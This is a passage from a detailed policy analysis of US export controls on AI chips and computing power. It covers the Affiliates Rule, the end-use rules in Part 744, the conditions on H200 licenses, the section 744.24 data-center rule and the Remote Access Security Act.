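The Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. Suppose a listed supercomputer maker owns 35 percent of a server company in Malaysia and a listed research institute owns 15 percent. Neither controls the company, and the company itself is not on any list. The rule still covers it because the two stakes total 50 percent.

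The two owners may face different restrictions. Say an exporter needs a license to send the supercomputer maker anything, and BIS presumes denial. For the research institute, only items on the control list need a license, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The stricter rules apply to the server company, so sending it even a desk lamp requires a license that BIS will probably refuse. The result would be the same if the institute held the 35 percent and the supercomputer maker the 15.

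Suppose the server company then sets up a joint venture in Thailand and keeps half of it. BIS treats the server company as if it were on the list, so its 50 percent stake is enough to extend the restrictions to the joint venture. The listed owners' combined economic interest in the joint venture is only 25 percent, because they own half of the server company.

If the research institute sells one percentage point of its stake to an unlisted investor, the total falls to 49 percent, and the automatic restriction no longer covers the server company or its Thai venture. The committee can still list such a company by name, and BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a red flag that calls for more checking. BIS also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

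In the Sugon listings, the 50 percent rule would have automatically covered Higon and one of its two chip companies, in which Higon had a majority stake. BIS described Higon's share in the other company only as "substantial", so the rule might have missed it. The rule wouldn't have helped with Central South CAD Center, which was NUDT under another name.

### What the seller has to find out

Under the 1993 guidance, an exporter that saw no red flag could generally rely on what a customer told it. The Affiliates Rule creates "an affirmative duty" to find out who owns the other parties to a sale. BIS can also hold an exporter strictly liable, so the exporter can face a civil penalty even if it honestly believed that no listed party was involved.

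BIS added Red Flag 29 for cases where an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't determine how much. The exporter must then establish the size of the stake, find a license exception that applies, or apply for a license and explain how it tried to establish the stake. If BIS concludes that listed parties own less than half of the customer, it returns the application because no license is needed.

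Companies first objected to the cost. Screening software compares a customer's name with the government's published lists, and BIS acknowledged that those lists would no longer include every customer covered by the license requirement. Exporters would have to trace a customer's shareholders, and the owners of those shareholders, often in countries with poor company records. BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this to comply with Treasury's rule, and that commercial vendors sell the necessary research.

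That answer is good for a large bank but weaker for some of the businesses in Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026), an alert from an American law firm. Farm exporters, for example, have had little reason to build an export control department, but under the Affiliates Rule they would have to trace the owners of a company that buys American grain. Parker Poe also says that no commercial screening tool adds up stakes across the different lists. BIS's vendors can presumably find that a listed company owns 35 percent of the Malaysian server maker, but the exporter may still have to notice the other 15 percent and add the two stakes itself.

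BIS expected the rule to add only 245 license applications a year. That estimate may be realistic, even if it seems low for a rule that reaches the subsidiaries of every company on the list. Few sellers will spend weeks preparing an application that BIS has said it will probably deny. If they don't apply, most of the rule's cost would be lost sales, which a count of applications doesn't include.

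Parker Poe also objects that foreign law may forbid an exporter to collect the ownership data, citing the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The GDPR protects information about living people, so it should seldom prevent an exporter from learning that one company owns another. It matters more when the chain of ownership includes family trusts or individual shareholders.

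The Chinese law is a more serious problem because it forbids organizations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies. An American exporter's Shanghai office might break Chinese law by asking a customer which blacklisted companies own its shares, but if the exporter ships without an answer, its head office might break American law.

Under red flag 29, such an exporter can tell BIS why it couldn't get the information and ask for a license. But Parker Poe describes BIS's licensing backlog as the longest in more than 30 years, and a customer that needs parts next month will buy them elsewhere. BIS has yet to respond to the public comments on the rule. It put them off to a later rulemaking when it suspended the rule, and again when it extended the suspension.

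### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule was in effect from September 29 to November 9, 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the administration would suspend it, and a White House fact sheet confirmed this on November 1, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then removed the rule's changes from the regulations until November 10, 2026, when they were to return automatically.

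The suspension was part of a trade deal with China. In return, China was to issue general licenses, which cover many shipments at once, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* notes that this effectively lifted some controls China had imposed since 2023.

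In August 2026, Parker Poe was still telling clients to prepare for the rule's return. On November 5, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed an extension to January 10, 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the delay.

China's side of the arrangement makes the reason fairly clear. On November 9 its Ministry of Commerce also extended two suspensions for two months. One suspended an April 2025 ban on exporting dual-use goods to 16 American organizations on China's export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other suspended measures against 11 American organizations on its "unreliable entity list". Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that the ministry was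 carrying out an agreement the two governments reached at trade talks in New York and Washington that September.

This is awkward for BIS, which had determined with four other departments in September 2025 that the old test was "not sufficient" to protect national security. Listed companies could set up subsidiaries just as easily in November as in September. The administration could answer that rare earths also matter to national security, because American manufacturers need them for weapons as well as cars, and that a threat to restore the rule helps maintain the supply. But an exporter deciding whether to pay for ownership research now has to guess how the next round of talks will go.

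The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for goods that the chip rules don't cover, such as ordinary server processors, network equipment and software. The headquarters rule applies to the chips whether or not anyone in a Chinese buyer's group is on the list. While the suspension lasts, an American company can generally sell the other goods to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed server maker without a license, provided it doesn't know that they are going to the parent or to a forbidden use.

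## From forbidden weapons uses to forbidden computing uses

An exporter may need a license because of what its customer will do with the goods, even if none of the customer's direct or indirect owners is listed. Part 744 of the EAR sets out these forbidden uses. Its early sections, reproduced in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* added military intelligence in January 2021, and the October 2022 chip rule added supercomputers and chip factories.

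Every rule in the table applies when the exporter knows of the forbidden use, and BIS can also impose each one by notice. The last column gives any other trigger. "Any" means any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not.

| Section | Forbidden use | Items | Where | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, and some work on reactors and fuel | Any | Everywhere except a list of close allies | None |
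| 744.3 | Missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 km, or of any range if they will carry weapons of mass destruction | Any | Country Group D:4 for the range test; nearly everywhere for the other | In D:4, the exporter can't determine the range or purpose |
| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Any | Everywhere | None |
| 744.21 | Military | Any for Belarus and Russia; a special list for the rest | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela | The buyer is on a published list of military end users |
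| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Any | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba | None |
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for the weapons above, chemical precursor plants or military intelligence | No US item needed | Varies with the use | None |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers | Chips, computers and parts in named list entries | D:5 or Macau | None |
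| 744.23 | Factories that make advanced chips | Any | D:5 or Macau | For listed chipmaking equipment and materials, the exporter doesn't know how advanced the factory is |

For China, the military rule is much narrower than the military-intelligence rule. An American company can send a desk lamp to an ordinary Chinese army barracks without a license, because lamps aren't on the military rule's list of items, but it needs a license if the lamp is for an army intelligence unit. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a license whenever the exporter knows the item is intended "entirely or in part" for a military-intelligence use.

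Section 744.6 controls the activities of US persons rather than goods. US persons are citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized in the United States, and anyone physically there. The "support" that the section restricts includes shipping goods between two foreign countries, even if the goods are outside US jurisdiction. An American in Singapore therefore needs a license to arrange the sale of a wholly Korean computer to a Chinese military intelligence service, though a Korean colleague might not. The October 2022 rule also applied the section to US persons who help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

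In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending the US-person controls to ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence services. Congress had given the bureau authority over Americans' dealings with specific foreign "military, security, or intelligence services".

### How large a computer has to be

Part 744 already had a rule about chips before 2022. Section 744.17, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of the regulations, restricts general-purpose microprocessors for military uses. Under that section, an exporter has to work out whether the customer's purpose is military. For the supercomputer rule, the purpose makes no difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) defined a supercomputer by its speed and size alone, as a system with:

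- a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers; and
- a volume of no more than 41,600 cubic feet.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is roughly a hall 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling.

An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them, or fewer than 190 eight-chip servers, reach 100 petaflops. The 500 servers in the Chilean order would easily make a supercomputer if they went into one hall in Shanghai.

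The 32-bit threshold matters for chips like the H20. Nvidia reduced that chip's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations per second, so a buyer would need about 100,000 of them to reach the 64-bit threshold. But the H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. The Institute for Progress argued that Tencent's H20s could have broken the supercomputer rule in this way.

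The volume limit prevents officials from adding up every computer a company owns in a city. It also lets builders stay under the threshold by spreading servers thinly enough that no space of that size holds 100 petaflops, though this would require longer cables and slow communication between chips.

BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a license for goods under specified control list entries when the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in China or another D:5 country. These include entries at the bottom of the list, such as 4A994 and 5A992, which cover fairly ordinary computers, parts and network equipment that normally go to China without a license. The rule covers installation, operation, maintenance and repair as well as construction, so a replacement server processor needs a license too,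 and no license exception applies.

The supercomputer rule is not a true catch-all, because it doesn't require a license for unlisted items such as steel racks and power cables. BIS would have to control those by letter. The next paragraph of section 744.23, on chip factories, is a true catch-all. An American company that knows a Chinese factory makes advanced chips (broadly, processors at the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer, and dense memory chips) needs a license to send anything, even a box of gloves, for use in making them.

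If the exporter knows that the factory makes chips but not how advanced they are, it still needs a license for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. The missile rule likewise requires a license when the exporter doesn't know a rocket's range. Both rules are stricter than the ordinary knowledge test because the exporter can't avoid the license requirement by not learning these details. The factory rule exempts packaging and testing that don't change the chip's technology level.

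### From purpose to power

The 1995 computer rules also had speed thresholds, but these applied to the computer being sold, and the rules still took account of the buyer. The 2022 rule's threshold applies to the computer the goods will go into, whether it will run a university's climate model or a warhead simulation.

Tianhe-2, which BIS linked to nuclear weapons work in 2015, shows how far apart the two tests can be. Its theoretical peak at the time was about 55 petaflops. The 2022 rule would cover a weather service's computer of twice that speed, but not Tianhe-2 as it then was. (The nuclear catch-all and the Entity List would still have applied to Tianhe-2.)

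There are good reasons to use computing power as the test. The same supercomputer can run both weather forecasts and weapons simulations, and an American parts supplier has no way to monitor which it runs. But the supplier can ask how many chips the hall will hold and compare the answer with the building's size and electricity supply. A buyer can still hide the total by splitting its orders among resellers, but it can no longer avoid the rule by stating a peaceful purpose.

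A fixed threshold also covers smaller installations as chips improve, even if BIS has not decided that smaller installations have become dangerous. When BIS wrote the rule, a buyer needed about 5,100 of Nvidia's A100s to reach 100 petaflops, or 1,500 H100s. Unlike TPP, the rule ignores speed on numbers shorter than 32 bits. A chip designer could therefore reduce speed on numbers of 32 bits or more and keep a very large AI cluster below both thresholds.

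### A model with many possible uses

In May 2025 BIS returned to controls based on purpose. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) describes three activities that may need a license when the person involved knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. All three involve training AI models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

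In the first case, a sale, an American supplier may need a license to ship chips to a Malaysian cloud company if it knows the company will use them to train such a model for a laboratory in Beijing. In the second, a cloud arrangement, the Malaysian company already has the chips, and BIS counts the change in their use as an in-country transfer even though no chip moves. The third case is support. An American engineer who takes a job fixing the laboratory's training runs may need a license even if the engineer never handles a chip, because BIS counts as support "any contract, service, or employment" that may assist the training.

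The headquarters rule already covers sales of top-tier chips to Chinese-owned companies, so the statement matters most when the chips' owner is not Chinese but has a Chinese customer.

Suppose the Beijing laboratory wants to train a general-purpose model that will write code, translate documents and answer questions. The model doesn't exist yet when the American supplier sells the Malaysian company the chips to train it, and even the laboratory can't say who will be using it in two years.

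On a narrow reading, the supplier needs a license only if it knows of a particular military-intelligence plan for the model. Here it knows of none, so it can ship. On a broad reading, the supplier may already know enough to need a license. If the laboratory releases its models for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do, it is highly probable that someone in Chinese military intelligence will use a good one. But on that reading, nearly every capable Chinese model would need a license, and BIS could have said so without mentioning weapons or intelligence. The narrow reading fits the statement better, but it leaves out most general-purpose models, including the most capable ones.

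Now suppose that two years later the laboratory signs a contract with an army reconnaissance unit to adapt the model for reading satellite photographs. The original sale remains legal, because its legality depends on what the supplier knew when it shipped. If the Malaysian company learns of the contract and lets the laboratory do the extra training on the same chips, the company may need a license, and so may the American engineer. But if the unit downloads the finished model and runs it on its own computers, the use of the chips in Malaysia hasn't changed, so nobody there needs to apply for a license, even though the model has reached the user BIS was worried about.

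BIS kept a looser test for the Entity List, warning that it may list foreign companies for training models that "could support" such uses, even if the companies break no rule. A general-purpose model could support almost anything, so the Malaysian company may have more to fear from a listing than from a prosecution. Reed Smith, a law firm, warned that foreign companies could also be listed for supplying foreign-made items to these uses. The threat may make cloud companies more careful, but they can't tell in advance which customers BIS will object to. In November 2026, BIS dropped the purpose test for large amounts of rented computing power in its data center rule, section 744.24.

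### Promises as a condition of approval

By then BIS had also tried letting buyers have the chips under licenses that depend on promises about their use. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

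A sample from every shipment must be tested in the United States, by an independent laboratory headquartered there, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than described in the application. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

A volume cap also limits the total computing power of each chip model sent to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the model came out. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States by the day it applied, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises whenever American customers buy more, so it sets no fixed limit on the computing power China accumulates.

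The other conditions concern the users. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no barred party will get remote access to them. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and secures the building. BIS also requires a list of intended cloud customers located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

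If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its cloud customers may pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users the license application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees. This addresses the Beijing laboratory's finished model, which the May 2025 statement largely missed. Read literally, the restriction also forbids a cloud company such as Alibaba, which publishes many of its models, from publishing the weights of a model it trained on H200s, since it can't disclose in advance everyone who will download them.

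Like an is-informed letter, a written condition spares the government from proving what Nvidia suspected on the day of the sale. But officials still have to detect when a barred user gets access. They can check the laboratory tests and American sales figures in the United States, but customer screening and the movement of model weights take place largely inside China. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the conditions are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

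There are also doubts about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. That doesn't prove any particular buyer was unsuitable, but the quality of case-by-case review depends on how much time officials have for each case.

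### What became of the H200 sales

President Trump had announced the sales in December 2025, with 25 percent of the proceeds to go to the government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the government collects the money as a tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. Using a tariff probably avoids the legal ban on charging for an export license.

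In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

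The first deliveries of H200 chips under Chinese import licenses went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

The United States had approved ten buyers, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared US export controls.

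Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales included all 600,000 chips in storage, each chip would have sold for about $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sold, or the storage figure may be too high.

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. China's import policy had limited the sales more than any promise in the license applications, and most of those promises apply only once a Chinese company is running the chips.

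## Computing power rented from data centers abroad

Nvidia's B200 chip is too powerful for the case-by-case licenses that BIS opened to China in January 2026. Until November 2026, though, a Chinese company could generally rent B200s in a data center in another country, such as Indonesia or Japan, without a license, because no chip was exported to China. The company sent its data and code to the data center over the internet and received the finished AI model the same way.

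This followed from BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter of the technical data its customers produce and send abroad. In 2011 it added that the company needs no licenses for foreign IT staff who could see such data. In 2014 it decided that customers who run a program on someone else's server, without downloading it, have not received an export. BIS based these opinions on particular facts and never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud, but it didn't replace them when it began to restrict AI chips in 2022.

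Chinese companies took advantage of the gap. According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan notes that such rentals were legal even if the data center was in the United States. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents, according to an essay by Michelle Nie excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026).

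### How much Chinese companies rent

The think tank IAPS reports that Chinese companies could have remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise China's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 supplies, whatever chips it comes from.)

The number is the lower end of a very wide range in King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post in the newsletter The Substrate. King based this number on press reports of Chinese companies renting chips.

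The upper end is about 9 million H100-equivalents. King began with an estimate that chipmakers sold about 20 million from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power left 16 million. Subtracting the chips that serve the leading American AI developers left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. That is roughly all the computing power in the world that anyone could rent commercially, so it is a poor guide to how much Chinese companies actually use. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, but stresses that nobody knows. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated about 1 million.

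Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. These chips are separate from the rented ones in King's figure, but they affect the percentage by which renting increases China's computing power. An increase of 60 percent implies that China otherwise has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar amount, about 1.2 million, from legal purchases and Chinese production alone. With the smuggled chips, China's total is nearly 1.9 million, and the rented computing power would increase it by a little over a third.

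Estimates of computing power rented abroad rest on the deals that reporters happened to find. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't make much better estimates unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

### What section 744.24 requires

BIS closed part of the gap with section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The section requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

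The rule depends on where the data center's customers come from, so the data center doesn't have to be in one of those countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly reported that it does.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the chips in entry 3A090, except for the high-bandwidth memory in one of its paragraphs, as well as computers that contain the chips, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. American export rules normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but Section 744.24 does not, so a company can't avoid it by building American chips into a foreign server.

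A customer counts if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in a D:5 country or Macau. The case of the British cloud company Nscale shows why the rule looks at the parent. Nscale supplied more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale's filings for an American stock listing didn't directly mention ByteDance, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A chip seller that relied on those papers would have seen that Nscale was British, operated in Norway and had a customer in Singapore, but not that the customer had a Chinese parent.

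The rule also covers indirect access, so the result would be the same if ByteDance rented the computing power through a reseller. BIS expects both chip exporters and data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

### Two data centers in Norway

A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center would need 758 of them to exceed the threshold, or about 333 B200s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) used almost the same H100 conversion for the AI Diffusion Rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. The ByteDance deal in Norway is about six times the threshold, and Tencent's deal in Japan is about 45 times.

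Suppose a Norwegian cloud company has data centers in Oslo and Bergen, with 2,000 H100s in each. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI laboratory wants to rent 400 chips in each building. That comes to about 6.3 million TPP per building, roughly half the threshold.

If the two buildings operate separately, the Norwegian company can accept the order without a license. But the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Oslo and Bergen buildings are linked this way, the laboratory has 800 chips and about 12.7 million TPP, and the rule applies. Cutting the order to 350 chips in each building would reduce the total to 11.1 million.

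If the Norwegian company orders another 1,000 H100s from California for its linked sites, and the seller knows about the Beijing laboratory, the seller needs a license. BIS describes the requirement as covering chips "destined for use in data centers" that serve such customers, so it seems to apply to the whole order, even if the company has reserved the new chips for a Norwegian bank. The company therefore has a good reason to serve its Chinese customers from a separate building with a separate network, an arrangement Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider.

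If the seller doesn't know about the laboratory, this rule doesn't require it to get a license before shipping. The same is true if the Norwegian company has no Chinese customers when it places the order. If the company signs up the laboratory two years later, the company itself needs a license, because it has changed how chips under US jurisdiction are used. This applies whether it bought the chips directly from California or secondhand from a Swedish firm.

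The threshold is low for a rule about training advanced models. It is about a seventh of the computing power INF Tech rented, and Tan thought INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold would draw about one megawatt, while in its May 2025 guidance BIS asked for extra scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts. BIS says it wants to control computing power that can run advanced models as well as train them, which helps explain the lower number. Because TPP measures speed, renting 800 H100s for a week seems to exceed the threshold just as renting them for five years does.

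### Several Chinese customers in one building

It is less clear what happens if Alibaba and Tencent each rent 400 H100s in the same building, because only their combined total exceeds the threshold.

BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether computing power is counted separately for each customer or added up across customers. One sentence describes a significant volume going to "an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau, which suggests counting each customer separately, but others refer to significant volumes going to "companies". The law firm Wiley Rein uses the singular in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster uses the plural and urges companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power. The threshold is for "aggregate" TPP, but that could mean adding up chips and linked buildings, not necessarily customers.

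The rule controls much more if a data center has to add up the computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers. Splitting 670,000 H100-equivalents into amounts below the threshold would then take nearly 900 unlinked data centers. If each customer counts separately, a single data center could supply 700 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese companies, or 14,000 in all, without a license. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator will use the combined total.

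### Recommendations, and customers who were already there

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products or a social media company uses to choose videos. It considers them less of a threat to national security.

For the most part, section 744.24 lets BIS avoid asking what a Chinese customer is doing with rented chips, but the exemption depends on how they are used. ByteDance needs computing power to choose videos for TikTok users, and it also develops language models. A data center could supply it with 2,000 B200s for the videos without a license, but would need one to supply them for the language models. ByteDance could switch the chips from one job to the other without telling anyone. Tan writes that cloud companies have the technical means to monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers'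 privacy. A data center that relies on the exemption will have to either start checking or trust its customer's word.

The rule also covers data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when it came out. They have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power under contracts of five to seven years, so many providers will have to get a license, reduce what they supply, or break a contract.

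### The five countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The license is required regardless of what the seller knows about the customer.

BIS's stated reason for the five-country requirement is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone may move the chips to a forbidden buyer. The requirement also helps BIS control rented computing power. A new cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor may not have any customers when it orders its chips. If the seller knows of no Chinese tenant, section 744.24 doesn't require a license, and BIS may never hear about the order. Under the five-country requirement, the seller has to apply for a license before shipping the chips. BIS can then ask who will use them, set conditions on remote access, or refuse.

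This approach returns to the oldest kind of export control, in which the destination country determines whether a sale needs a license. It makes sense where BIS doesn't trust sellers to find out what their customers will do. But BIS gives up the main advantage of a catch-all, not restricting sales to innocent buyers. For example, a Brazilian hospital that wants a server full of H100s now has to wait for a license, just as a front company does.

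BIS made a large exception for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, which can receive the chips in the five countries without this license if the required reports are filed. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Japanese or Malaysian competitor. Section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft rented 800 of the H100s there to Alibaba.

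Chinese customers can also look for data centers elsewhere. Neither Norway nor Japan is among the five countries, so only section 744.24 would apply there, which depends on what the seller or the data center knows. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse position in the American export control system.

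### Controlling the chips instead of the service

Congress gave BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS has said in its own opinions that renting out computing power is none of these. Section 744.24 therefore controls the chips. BIS can require a license to ship a chip to Norway or to change the chip's use there, and so it indirectly controls the Norwegian company's cloud business. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

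The legal basis for this is fairly strong for new shipments. The American weapons catch-all has always let officials block the export of a pump because of what the buyer will do with it, and exporting a chip to a data center that serves a Beijing laboratory is not so different. Tan, writing before the rule came out, thought BIS could already attach conditions about remote access to its chip export licenses.

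Changes of use are easier to dispute. The Norwegian company bought its chips to rent them out, and it is still renting them out after the Beijing laboratory becomes a customer. It could argue that the chips' use is the same and only the customer has changed. BIS would answer that the laboratory is now the one using the chips, and that an in-country transfer includes a change in end user.

BIS has the weakest case against data centers that already had Chinese customers and keep serving them. No chips have moved and the customers are the same, so it is hard to identify a transaction that needs a license. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". But BIS may not need to win in court, because data centers need new chips every few years and the threat of losing access to them could be enough to make them comply.

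The choice to control chips also leaves out data centers in the United States. Selling chips to a company in Virginia isn't an export, so the company can rent them to Alibaba without a license under section 744.24. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Chinese companies have probably preferred other countries so far because US intelligence agencies have more power to collect information inside the United States, but the November rule gives the companies a reason to reconsider.

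### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for remote access itself. BIS could then control the rental wherever the chips were, including in a data center in Virginia, without showing that anyone had exported or transferred them. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying the items, the customers and the policy for granting licenses, because the act would not create a license requirement on its own.

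The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill that December. The House passed Lawler's bill in January 2026, and as of August 2026 it was still in the Senate Banking Committee. Based on descriptions by Latham & Watkins and IAPS, the House and Senate texts differ considerably.

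| | House (H.R. 2683) | Senate (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 | In committee as of August 2026 |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the control list |
| By what means | Any network connection, including cloud services | Cloud infrastructure only |
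| Dangers covered | Any use the Secretary finds could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy | Includes training AI models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or abusive surveillance |

"Cloud infrastructure" in the Senate text means renting bare computers and installing one's own software. IAPS objects that a company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform, where the cloud company also supplies the training tools. It wants the Senate to add such platforms to the definition.

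The House text appears broad enough to cover finished software too. BIS could then restrict who uses an American AI model over the internet. Lutnick tried to do this with Anthropic's models in June, under powers much less suited to the purpose. IAPS thinks Congress could use the act to set limits on BIS's power to do this, so that officials would rely less on such improvised methods.

The Senate text may also miss some companies that section 744.24 covers. According to IAPS, the Senate text applies to companies located or headquartered in the listed countries, and to people subject to those countries' jurisdiction. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary does not clearly fit any of these categories, but section 744.24 covers it because of its parent company.

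In arguing for the bill, McCormick said that bad actors can train models on American chips remotely and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". A data center that challenged the November rule would surely quote him against BIS. BIS could reply that he was talking about renting computing power, and that the rule requires a license only for the chips themselves.

### The department's reasons and the objections

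BIS argues that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls. A Chinese-owned company already needed a license to receive the chips anywhere in the world, so it made little sense to let the same company use them over the internet. Tan calls this the core argument for cloud controls. It is a strong argument because an AI model trained in Norway works just as well in Beijing. According to the BIS press release (2026), the rule was, unusually, "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

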